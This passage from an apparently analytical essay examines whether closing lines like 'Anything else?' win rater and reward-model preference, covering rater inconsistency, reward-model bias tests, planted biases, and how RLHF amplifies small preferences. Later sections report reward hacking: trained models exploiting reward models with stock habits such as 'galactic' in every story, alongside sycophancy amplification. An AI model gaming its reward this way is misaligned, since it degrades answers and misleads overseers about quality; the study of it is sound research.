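The researchers considered two reasons for the effect. In an earlier manuscript, they emphasised the pleasure of talking about oneself. People wrote more when their partners asked more questions, and the extra writing statistically accounted for part of the increase in liking. In the published version, they emphasised responsiveness, which means listening to, understanding, valuing and caring about the other person. Independent coders rated the frequent question-askers as slightly more responsive (4.68 against 4.37 on a seven-point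 scale). In that version, they also linked liking to follow-up questions in particular, which ask people to say more about what they have just said.

Neither reason fits "Anything else?" very well. The phrase doesn't show that the assistant has understood anything, because it would suit any conversation. A rater also votes before answering it, so the pleasure of answering can't have influenced the vote, although the prospect of answering might. A topical follow-up question such as "What are you having with it?" or a check-in that mentions the user's problem would test the interest explanation better.

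### Partners and outsiders

Huang and colleagues also tested whether outsiders would like the question-askers. They had 612 people read transcripts from the second experiment, with at least three readers per transcript. According to the earlier manuscript, these readers liked the people told to ask many questions no more than the people told to ask few (p = 0.24). If anything, they preferred the people who had received many questions, perhaps because those people had revealed more about themselves. In the published analysis, the readers' response to question-asking differed significantly from the partners' (p = 0.001), so noise alone probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect among readers.

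Asking for advice seems to work in a similar way. The manuscript describes an earlier study by Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015), in which people thought someone more competent for asking their advice, but observers didn't. Asking for advice is very different from offering to draft an email, so this is little evidence for or against the competence explanation. But it suggests that some of the goodwill a question earns comes only from the person being asked.

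A hired rater who compares replies to a stranger's message is much like a transcript reader, so the interest explanation predicts little or no gain from closing questions in such data. HH-RLHF annotators and Chatbot Arena visitors are more like conversation partners, because they compare replies to messages they wrote themselves. Yet closing questions were associated with winning in HH-RLHF and with losing on Arena, so the distinction between partners and outsiders can't explain that difference by itself.

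The experiments are hard to apply to chat assistants for other reasons too. The participants were trying to get to know each other, while someone who asks an assistant how to boil eggs usually just wants the answer. The experiments compared asking roughly ten questions over a whole conversation with asking roughly four, which is different from comparing one closing question with none. The participants also believed that another person wanted to hear their answers. Users may not believe that of an assistant, particularly one that ends every reply the same way.

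The third study in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask* found that speed daters who asked more follow-up questions were more likely to get second dates. *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* reanalysed those data and reached different conclusions, but the original researchers dispute the reanalysis. The disagreement is about the speed dates, where nobody controlled how many questions people asked, and not about the two chat experiments. A later *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"* reports that an independent audit found minor errors in how the researchers had reported some results but confirmed all of the paper's conclusions.

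### When people can answer the assistant's questions

Experiments with chat assistants give more direct evidence, and they show that people's reactions to a question depend partly on whether they can answer it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which people asked an assistant about their own health. In the first, ten people tried one version that answered immediately and then asked for details, and another that asked clarifying questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked questions first.

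This seems to contradict the preference for direct answers in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, where participants judged single replies to a stranger's message. The health participants had symptoms of their own, could answer the questions, and saw how their answers changed the advice. The contrast is consistent with the limits of single-turn pairwise comparisons, but it doesn't show that questions are generally popular. Symptoms are an unusually good reason to ask for details, and a result of eight out of ten is compatible with a rate of roughly 44% to 97% in the wider population.

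In the largest of the Google studies, 130 people each used two assistants in random order. One was a standard Gemini model, which asked no question in 90% of its first replies. The other had extra training to seek details and asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies. The second assistant's current answer stayed visible in a separate column, so its questions accompanied the answer instead of replacing it.

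When participants compared the assistants, they preferred the one that asked more questions for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it tailored the conversation to them, and how well it understood their goals. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which assistant they would choose for a future topic. If participants gave only one overall rating, it might resemble their answer about helpfulness or their answer about future use.

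This is the best evidence in the section that people can like questions alongside a complete answer. But Sayres and colleagues point out that the assistants differed in layout as well as behaviour, so the preference reflects both. Most of the questions also asked for clarification, such as whether the user had recently had an infection. An assistant that needs this information has a better reason to ask than one that ends with "Anything else?" The result therefore supports asking for useful details, but supports stock closing lines only to the extent that people react to them in the same way.

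### Whether people read the last line

The position explanation depends on raters reading to the end, and the second Google study suggests they may not. Only one of ten participants directly answered the assistant's clarifying questions, compared with nearly everyone in the first study. Asked why, participants said they hadn't always noticed the questions or thought them necessary. One said of a reply, "It just ends with some rhetorical questions to consider."

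Sayres and colleagues attribute this mainly to long replies with questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Participants scanned these replies for relevant information, while people in the first study more often read the whole answer. In their third study, they always put the questions either at the end or in a separate column, and they report that this kind of change restored engagement with the questions.

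Raters may therefore not pay a closing line as much attention as the position explanation assumes. They may notice it in a two-sentence answer but miss it in a long one. If so, position should have its largest effect in short replies. The length explanation also predicts the largest effect there, so an experiment would need to vary position and length separately. It could do this by moving the same offer from the end of a reply to the beginning, which changes the offer's position without adding any words.

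Paid raters may read more carefully than people looking for help with a health problem, because reading is their job, but the raters may also be in a hurry.

### How stable raters' preferences are

Raters may have no reaction to a closing line, though all six explanations assume that they do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers often treat ratings as genuine preferences when they aren't. Borrowing from survey research, they distinguish non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. If two replies give equally good instructions for boiling an egg, a rater may have no preference between them but still have to pick one.

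Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In PRISM, the same person's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a user's request was, the figure was 240 of 673 pairs (36%).

One PRISM rater scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, then 50, then 100. The user had written "Hello" and the assistant had replied, "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The reply is little more than an offer of help, and the rater evidently had no settled view of how good it was.

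Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at the 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in the rating process and one as a real but unsettled opinion. Because they had selected these cases for their inconsistency, the figures don't show how many ratings in general lack a real preference. They also classified a case as a non-attitude when they judged that the exchange gave the rater nothing to have an opinion about, so it is unsurprising that non-attitudes were concentrated in generic exchanges such as greetings.

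Scores out of 100 may also be less stable than choices between two replies. A person can forget whether "good" meant 60 or 80 last time and still know which of two answers is better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better. A closing line is more likely to matter when neither reply is clearly better.

Random answers wouldn't create a preference for closing invitations, but they would make one look smaller. If a share n of raters choose at random and the rest pick the reply with the invitation with probability p, the observed rate is:

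0.5n + (1 − n)p

With 20% choosing at random, an observed 54% means that the others picked the invitation 55% of the time.

Constructed preferences are a bigger concern because they can all favour the same kind of reply. A rater choosing between two equally good answers may look for any visible difference, and the closing offer might be the only one. The rater could then choose that reply because it seems more helpful, even if they had never cared about closing offers before. If so, the effect should be strongest when the answers are nearly identical and shrink as the difference in quality grows. It might also disappear if people scored each reply separately, since psychologists have long known that people sometimes choose one option in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score.

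An overall preference of 54% can also describe very different groups of raters. It could mean that 54% of people always like closing offers and 46% always dislike them, or that everyone is almost indifferent and picks the offer 54% of the time. If the same people judged the same pairs again, they would all repeat their choices in the first case, but would do so only about half the time in the second. A lasting split would give developers a reason to let users choose. If people are almost indifferent, a reward model would be learning a preference that hardly matters to anyone.

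Inconsistent raters can also shift the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher than the other half's. Removing the inconsistent raters changed whether the majority judged a request harmful in 18.6% of cases. These were judgements about harm, so they don't show whether less consistent raters like closing check-ins, offers and questions more or less than others do. Researchers could find out by repeating some comparisons in a preference dataset.

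### A possible effect of stress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters' preferences may also change with their working conditions, an effect they call a rater state shift. For example, someone who has spent hours on distressing material might come to prefer more emotionally supportive replies. Colleagues doing the same work might change in the same direction, in which case averaging their choices would not remove the bias.

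In the paper's model, the reward model learns an average of raters' preferences across the states they were in. Suppose rested raters pick replies with a closing invitation 50% of the time and strained raters pick them 60% of the time. If strained raters supply a third of the labels, the overall rate is about 53%. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that strain affects preferences for closing lines.

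Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as an untested hypothesis and propose a way to test it. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from people who compare replies. They also focus mainly on emotional support and validation, so applying the idea to "Anything else?" is a further extrapolation. A direct test would follow individual raters through a shift to see whether their choices change, but preference datasets don't reliably identify which rater gave each label.

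## Controlled tests of reward models

No published study appears to have measured how a closing offer, check-in or generic closing question affects a reward model's scores. The closest test is of a sign-off. Wang and colleagues had language models add "Hope this helps!" to the end of answers to Python debugging questions, and a leading reward model scored the new versions about 0.9 points higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that raters would pick the version with the phrase about 71 times in 100. Researchers have tested length, formatting and a few stock phrases much more thoroughly. All of these can change a reward model's scores substantially, though not always upwards.

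### How a counterfactual pair isolates a feature

Wang and colleagues score counterfactual pairs, with and without a feature A, and summarise the results with two averages:

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

J(A) = average of the judge's verdicts, where 1 is a win for the version with A, 0 is a loss and 0.5 is a tie

By their rule, a bias must have R(A) above 0 and J(A) below 0.5. Suppose that adding "Anything else?" to the end of three answers about eggs changes their reward scores by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1, so R(A) is 0.1. If the judge calls two of the pairs ties and prefers the plain answer in the third, J(A) is 0.33, and the question would count as a bias. Three pairs could easily produce this result by chance, so the researchers also check both measures for statistical significance.

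The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time, and the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find features to test, Wang and colleagues collected replies from six open models on 20 topics and showed another language model the replies with their scores. That model proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring replies. The researchers kept the most promising features, asked for variations on them, and repeated this over several rounds.

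To make each pair, a language model rewrites a reply to add the feature, with instructions to change as little as possible and to keep the length, style and tone. If the rewriter also tidies up a clumsy sentence, the tidying may be what raises the score. Wang and colleagues therefore used rewriters from three companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and looked for effects that held up with at least two of them. In lists of ideas for TikTok videos, the effect of replacing short, punchy lines with long bullet points depended heavily on the rewriter. The score rose by 6.37 with one, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the others.

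The comparison still has a weakness, because only one reply in each pair had been rewritten. Few of the original replies had the features, so the researchers used the originals, unchanged, as the versions without them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoid this by rewriting twice, first to add the feature and then to make a new version without it. They compare the two rewritten versions, so any general polish from rewriting should appear in both.

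### What happened with "Hope this helps!"

Seventeen candidates reached the final test, which used prompts that weren't in the search. Ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge. "Hope this helps!" was not one of them, because its result with the judge was neutral. The table shows it beside four other candidates, with one figure for each rewriter.

| Feature | Type of prompt | R(A) | J(A) |
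|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Adds notes on assumptions to the code's documentation | Python debugging | +0.77, +0.56, +0.26 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.35 |
| Opens by claiming to be objective "As an AI" | Political opinions | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.40 |
| Puts three spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
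| Suggests professional support if the topic is distressing | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 |

There is little doubt that the phrase raised the reward model's score. The increase was close to 0.9 with every rewriter, and the p-value was 7.8 × 10⁻⁴² after correction for the number of candidates. The judge's win rate was 0.50 each time, probably because it rated most pairs as ties, although equal numbers of wins and losses would give the same figure. Candidates reached the final test only if they had done badly with the judge in an earlier round, so the phrase must have done badly then, but that result did not recur on new prompts.

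The preference for "Hope this helps!" therefore isn't a confirmed bias under Wang and colleagues' rule. It still looks like a bias in the ordinary sense, since the reward model adds almost a point for a line that the judge rates as worth nothing, but that reading depends on trusting the judge. The researchers argue that the choice of judge shouldn't matter much, because the biases they found are clearly undesirable. This is convincing for triple spacing but not for a polite sign-off, which two sensible judges could rate differently.

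"Hope this helps!" is only three words long, so its length is unlikely to explain the increase, but its exclamation mark might. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the things that reward models can favour. However, Wang and colleagues also checked seven formatting features on 512 varied prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text. They note that this roughly matches an earlier study, *From Lists to Emojis*, in which a reward model gave lower scores to replies with exclamation marks. Repeating the test with a full stop instead would show whether the exclamation mark caused the increase.

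Results for Python questions do not necessarily carry over to other subjects. Triple spacing raised scores by 2.37 on prompts about conspiracy theories, but lowered them by 2.20 on Python debugging and by 3.68 on workplace emails. Similarly, a sign-off that raises the score by 0.9 after a piece of code could have no effect after advice about a break-up.

The addition in the last row of the table is the closest in form to a closing offer, because it is a whole sentence that points to a next step. In one printed example, "I can't help with that" is followed by a line about speaking to a mental health professional. But that line more than doubles the reply's length and adds advice, so a large increase is weak evidence about offers such as "Would you like me to…?" Another candidate, for TikTok prompts, is described as "Offer a silent, natural-sound/ASMR variant for each idea." Here "offer" means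 including the variants in the reply, not proposing to write them.

Some of the printed pairs in the study end with "Is there anything else I can help you with?" in both versions, so comparing them doesn't show the question's effect. The search could have picked it up as a feature, since the models that wrote the replies clearly used it. But its absence from the final list is weak evidence about its effect, because the search dropped any feature that the judge didn't rate as bad, as well as any that lowered the reward model's score. It would therefore have dropped a harmless question that raised the score by half a point.

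*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a different search that could also miss such a question. For each reward model, it starts from 50 preference pairs and generates possible explanations for each score gap. It keeps an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with a person who had a clear preference and changing the proposed feature in both directions affects the scores as predicted. Fifty pairs from HH-RLHF would contain only four or five that differ on a generic closing question, and the search could detect its effect only if the reward model contradicted the rater in at least one of those.

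### Length can raise or lower a score

Length is the best-known bias of reward models, though the evidence about it has become more complicated. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to the link between length and reward. Many later papers treat a preference for longer replies as the default fault of reward models.

A reward model can favour longer replies even when its training data don't favour them on average. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained one on a dataset whose chosen examples averaged 623 tokens and whose rejected examples averaged 707, counting the prompt. On a separate benchmark, its scores still rose with length, with a correlation of 0.533. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned a false rule. They may be right, but the longer replies in the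 benchmark may also have been better, and a correlation can't separate the two explanations.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with primary-school maths problems. They took an incorrect and a correct solution to each problem. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded.

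| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution | Picks the padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better than chance unless the correct answer was also the longer one. The four newer models favoured shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long replies, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

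Skywork-Llama-8B is the same model as Skywork-V2-8B, so the reward model that adds 0.9 for "Hope this helps!" gives lower scores to padding, at least in maths. This makes it even less likely that the sign-off scores well because the model prefers longer text in general. But on RewardBench 2, where nobody controlled the content, the same model's scores correlated positively with length (0.267), presumably because longer replies there tended to say more. Correlation alone could similarly give the wrong sign for the effect of closing offers.

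The padded solutions were nearly three times as long as the concise ones, so the effect of adding one sentence can't be estimated simply by scaling down the result. Adding the 13-word egg offer to a 171-word solution would lengthen it by about 8%. The model that did the padding may also have introduced confusing steps, which a reward model should penalise.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) also gives one example of extra text lowering a score. The prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the reward model's score drops when the reply goes on to an eleventh. But an eleventh number breaks the instruction, which "Anything else?" usually doesn't, so the example mainly shows that a reward model can penalise a reply that runs on too long.

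Nikulkov's method may be more useful here than his example. Developers normally train a reward model to give a meaningful score only at the very end of a reply. Halfway through, the ordinary models he trained identified the better of two replies between 48% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. His version has extra training so that the score at each token predicts the final one. The contribution of token k is then:

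d(k) = score after token k − score after token k − 1

Summing d over the closing sentence would give the change in score across that sentence, but the score just before it is already a prediction of how the reply will end. If most training replies end with an offer, the prediction includes the offer's usual value, so the sum shows only how the actual ending compares with the expected one. Comparing the scores of complete replies with and without the closing sentence avoids this problem.

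### Short phrases that change the verdict

A hedging phrase can make a reward model score a correct answer below an incorrect one. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers from four benchmarks and compared them with plainly stated incorrect ones. On average, the five reward models picked the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often with the phrase than without it. When Skywork-Llama-8B could tell the right answer from the wrong one, it scored the plain version above the hesitant version in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

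A reward model that gives low scores to doubt might also give low scores to check-ins, because "Does that make sense?" can suggest that the assistant doubts its own explanation. Offers and generic closing questions don't suggest this. If this guess is right, a reward model could favour one kind of closing invitation and penalise another, and a study that grouped them together would find very little effect.

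In another experiment, Fein and colleagues changed only the end of the answer, adding "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high", and recorded which version scored highest. A good reward model should favour high confidence when the answer is right and low confidence when it's wrong. The correlation between the favoured ending and correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B and zero for DeBERTa. So in some reward models, the value of a last line depends loosely on what comes before it. A closing offer could likewise raise the score of a complete answer and lower the score of an incomplete one.

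### How few skewed pairs it takes

Li and colleagues also planted formatting biases, using a procedure from *From Lists to Emojis*. They added two kinds of artificial pairs to 71,600 ordinary preference pairs. In roughly 500 pairs (0.7% of the training pairs), a reply in bold beat an identical reply without bold. In roughly 1,000 others (1.4%), a reply formatted as a list beat its plain version.

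The reward model trained on this mixture scored the bold version higher in 89.0% of test comparisons and the list version higher in 92.5%. When the researchers left out the planted pairs, the figures were 49.0% and 52.5%.

It's tempting to apply this to closing lines. The generic closing question in HH-RLHF, with its 54% win rate in 9% of pairs, has about 0.7 more wins than losses per 100 pairs in the dataset, almost the same surplus as the planted bold text. But the two surpluses give a reward model very different lessons. For one pair, the training loss is:

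loss = −log sigmoid(score of the chosen reply − score of the rejected reply)

In the planted pairs, bold always wins and nothing else differs, so the loss keeps falling as the reward gap between bold and plain text grows. When a feature wins only 54% of the time, a large gap greatly increases the loss on the other 46% of pairs, and the best gap is only about 0.16. The real replies also differ in other ways that could explain the wins. Consistent labels on near-identical pairs therefore affect the reward model far more than a slight preference across many mixed pairs, and the planted results don't show that a 54% preference would become an 89% one.

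A second experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to that situation, because the planted phrase is not always in the chosen reply. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training replies, putting it on the chosen reply in 70% of the affected cases and on the rejected reply in the rest. They then tested accuracy on unaltered pairs and on pairs in which every rejected reply began with the phrase.

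With 80% of the training data affected, accuracy fell from 86.4% on the unaltered pairs to 79.7% on the altered ones. With 40% affected, it fell from 84.4% to 82.6%, no larger a drop than in a control condition where the phrase appeared equally often in chosen and rejected replies (87.0% to 84.8%). So a stock phrase with a 70:30 advantage in 40% of the data had almost no measurable effect on the rankings. It might still have raised scores slightly, since a small bonus would be hard to detect in test pairs with a clear difference in quality. Testing pairs of equal quality would have revealed it.

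These planted preferences show what a reward model can learn, not what reward models in use have learned. The same caution applies to the reward-model biases that researchers invent for auditing experiments, in which investigators try to discover what a model has learned. An item such as "ends replies with film recommendations" can look like a real finding about closing lines when someone quotes it out of context.

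### Where reward models and people disagree

To call a reward model's preference a fault, researchers need to know what people think of the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges.

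The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people slightly disfavoured features that the reward model scored higher.

Results varied a good deal around this average. Reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people also liked lists, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of those pairs. Most of the formatting preference in this study therefore seems to reflect what readers want. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

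Jargon is the most interesting comparison because the training data favoured it only slightly. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one reply used it, almost exactly the rate for generic closing questions in HH-RLHF. In the controlled pairs, the reward models trained on this data favoured jargon much more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that models amplify small patterns in their data. Their results fit that idea but don't establish it, since jargon may have accompanied something else that annotators liked, or the preference may have come from the underlying language model.

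Their measure of disagreement would need adjusting for closing lines. People could answer "tie", but the formula records only whether the majority favoured the altered reply. A pair that most people consider equal therefore counts as a vote against the alteration, and a reward model that scores the altered version even slightly higher counts as disagreeing with them. Jargon and vagueness probably produce few ties, but "Anything else?" could produce many, and the measure would then show serious disagreement where most people had no preference.

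LLM judges had faults too. They chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it in about half. The reward models were closer to people on sycophancy. The judges also differed markedly from people on length and vagueness. An LLM judge is therefore not an unbiased check on a reward model, especially on how it scores a polite or eager closing line. The judges in that study were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all older than the judge that Wang and colleagues used, and newer ones may do better.

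Fein and colleagues measured how typical each reply was of each of ten language models, compared with the others, and checked whether this predicted the reply's reward. The average correlation was about 0.1, but for individual models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in one direction or the other. This complicates any test of a familiar phrase. If a certain assistant often ends with "Would you like me to…?", a reward model might favour the line mostly because it resembles that assistant's writing, rather than because it is an invitation.

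### The test that would isolate an invitation

A direct test would take one answer and give it four endings. For the egg question, they could be:

| Ending | Last line |
|---|---|
| None | (the reply stops at "cold water") |
| Closing offer | "Would you like me to list the times for medium and hard yolks?" |
| Generic closing question | "Is there anything else that you would like me to help you with?" |
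| Neutral filler | "So that is six minutes of boiling, followed straight away by cold water." |

The three added lines are each 13 words long. Comparing the filler with no ending shows what the extra words do. The effect of the invitation is the difference between the offer and the filler:

invitation effect = score with the offer − score with the filler

Comparing the offer with the generic question shows whether it matters that the offer suits the conversation. None of the studies above made these comparisons, and no other published study appears to have.

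*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) used similar filler. It had GPT-4o rephrase a correct maths answer without adding information, then inserted the result at the end of the original. The aim was to plant a preference for wordiness in training data, but such filler also works as a control. Repetition isn't perfectly neutral, because some reward models give padding lower scores, which would make the offer look better than it is. Using several kinds of filler would show how much this matters.

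The test should also cover unfinished tasks. Suppose the user asked for the times for runny, medium and hard yolks, and the reply gives only the first. A closing offer to give the other two proposes work the user has already requested. Adding the offer may be better than not mentioning the missing times, but a reply that lists all three should score well above both. If the offer raised the partial answer's score close to that of the complete one, the reward model would be rewarding replies for withholding help, which is a more serious fault than favouring politeness.

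Such a test would be easier to control than most of those above. A short program can add the generic question to any reply. Someone has to write a suitable offer for each prompt, but the rest of the reply stays identical, with no rewriter who might also improve the answer. The researchers would need to remove any existing closing lines first, or some replies would end with two.

A test of closing offers wouldn't need to be large. In the "Hope this helps!" test, the 95% margins of error were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 for the three rewriters. With a margin of 0.10, a similar test of an offer could detect the gap of 0.16 that the HH-RLHF figure would imply. Choosing the models and prompts would take more care. Three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested come from one developer's training process, yet the five disagreed about whether extra length helps. The prompts should include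 code, advice and messages of thanks, since a line that suits one may be out of place in another.

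## What optimisation does to a small preference

In theory, training can make an assistant end most of its replies with a certain line even if replies with that line win only 54 of 100 comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this happens for any trait that a reward model scores slightly higher. Stock phrases have spread this way in published training runs. But in the one run that allows a rough comparison, the rise was smaller than the theory predicts, and some preference training has made questions rarer.

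### From a 54% preference to a habit

Developers usually don't let a chat model chase high scores without limit. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so training maximises:

average score − b × drift

The weight b sets how much drift costs. Drift is the average, over the new model's replies, of ln(new probability / starting probability), a quantity known as the KL divergence. The model that maximises this target follows a simple rule:

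new probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(score / b)

To apply the rule to a closing line, suppose that a share s of the starting model's replies end with one, and that the line adds d to the score of any reply. If the new model ends a share p of its replies this way, the part of the target that depends on p is:

p·d − b·[p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))]

The first term is the extra score and the second is the cost of drifting. The best p is the one where a small change no longer helps, which gives:

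p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × exp(d/b)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a closing line by exp(d/b).

For generic closing questions in HH-RLHF, d is ln(54/46), or about 0.16. Suppose 20% of the starting model's replies end with such a question, giving odds of 0.25. With b = 0.1, exp(d/b) is about 5, so the odds rise to 1.24 and the share to 55%. The next table gives the results for other values of b and for a model that starts at 1%.

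| b | Odds multiplied by | Share, starting from 20% | Share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 36% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 55% | 4.8% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 86% | 20% |
| 0.02 | about 3,000 | 99.9% | 97% |

At b = 1, the odds that the model uses the higher-scoring ending are multiplied by 54/46, the ratio of the raters' choices, so it uses that ending only slightly more often. As b shrinks, the model moves towards using it every time, however small its lead in score, even though raters chose the other ending 46 times in 100.

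Values of b as low as the one in the last row are used in practice. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used 0.02 to train a small Llama model. They also note that doubling every score has the same effect as halving b, so b means little unless you know the scale of the scores. Two reward models can rank every pair of replies identically and still produce assistants that behave differently, because one spaces its scores further apart. A test that only checks which reply each model scores higher would miss this difference.

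### Where the formula can go wrong

The worked example assumes that the reward model gives closing questions the same 0.16 advantage they had in the labels. It may have learned a smaller advantage or, as seems to have happened with jargon, a larger one. If d is zero, training leaves the odds unchanged, and if d is negative, it makes closing questions rarer.

The example also assumes that the ending is unrelated to the rest of the reply. In real replies the two are often related, and Shapira and colleagues give a more general condition that covers this case. A trait becomes more common if the average of exp(score/b) is higher for replies that have it than for replies that don't. When b is large, this amounts to comparing average scores. When b is small, the few highest-scoring replies dominate the average, so a trait can become more common even if replies that have it score lower on average,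 and vice versa.

For example, suppose that replies with a closing offer to list other egg times all score 0.2. Of the replies without an offer, 95% score 0, and the other 5% already list every time and score 1. Replies with an offer have the higher average, 0.2 against 0.05. At b = 0.5, training raises their share from 20% to about 22%. At b = 0.1, their share falls to about 0.2% because the complete replies become much more common. In this example, strong optimisation would remove almost all offers, provided that the reward model scores complete answers highly enough and the starting model sometimes writes them.

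The formula describes the end point of training, which a real run may never reach. Shapira and colleagues treat it as an idealisation that standard algorithms approach only when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Lamparth and colleagues trained for 600 steps with the same reward model that adds about 0.9 points for "Hope this helps!" after Python answers. If that bonus applied to every prompt, then under the formula with b = 0.02 practically every reply would end with the phrase, but the run could have stopped well short of that. A low b also doesn't make every trait drift. When the researchers trained on the reward model's scores alone, expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

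Best-of-n sampling applies a different and often weaker kind of pressure, which depends on how often a trait appears among the highest-ranked replies. If four draws differed only in their endings, one with a closing question would be chosen whenever there was one, and the share of replies with closing questions would rise from 20% to 59%. But if the rest of the reply makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, a bonus of 0.16 for a closing question rarely decides which reply is chosen, and the share rises only to about 23% with four draws and 25% with 16.

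### Why a closing line is easy to exploit

A model can earn the bonus for a generic closing question on every prompt by learning a single habit, whereas raising its score with better answers takes different knowledge for questions about eggs, tax and Python. The bonus may be small compared with the differences in quality between replies, but those differences partly cancel out over thousands of prompts, while the bonus always favours adding the question.

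A small preference can also affect many training updates. In their counselling study, Baldo and colleagues compared 16 replies to each prompt. If 20% of a model's replies end with a closing question, about 97% of groups of 16 will contain replies both with and without one, so nearly every update can favour the question. If only 1% do, about 15% of groups will contain both.

The drift penalty does little to stop a model from overusing a line that it already uses often. Raising the line's frequency from 20% of replies to all of them adds ln(1/0.2), or about 1.6, to the drift, however long the replies are. At b = 0.05, the penalty is 0.08 points per reply and the gain is about 0.13. Starting from 1%, the penalty would be 0.23 points and the gain 0.16, so the change would lower the net score. The example replies used in instruction fine-tuning may therefore matter a great deal, because they help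 set the starting rate.

A closing offer such as "Would you like me to list the times for medium and hard yolks?" is harder to exploit than "Anything else?" because the offer has to be relevant. But "Would you like me to…?" still fits almost any prompt.

Baldo and colleagues found an extreme case of a feature that can be added to any reply. They trained a story-writing model on a reward model's scores alone, and by the end of training almost all of its short stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

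### The counselling experiment

The counselling study by Baldo and colleagues includes the training run most relevant to closing lines. They started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a released chat model that they had already fine-tuned for clinical use, and trained it for 200 steps. As an outside check, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which the model counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each and a judge model rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

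The reward model's scores rose throughout. MindEval scores rose to a peak of 3.69, then fell to 3.37 by step 200. Following earlier work such as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the researchers treat this combination as the sign that a model is exploiting its reward. Two other judge models' ratings of the same conversations also declined. The largest fall, from 3.29 to 2.52, was on a scale for natural language free of repeated phrases and templates.

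In a second run, another language model inspected 32 recent replies every five steps and listed any bad habits it found in the high-scoring ones. Each reply then lost half a point for every listed habit it showed. This run ended with a MindEval score of 3.80.

The inspector listed 20 habits over the 200 steps. "Stacked multi-part questions", meaning two or more distinct questions in one reply, joined the list at step 37. This was one of the most common habits, and the penalty made it rarer without removing it. At the end of training, over 90% of replies from the model without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits. That model averaged more than four habits per reply, while the model with penalties averaged fewer than two.

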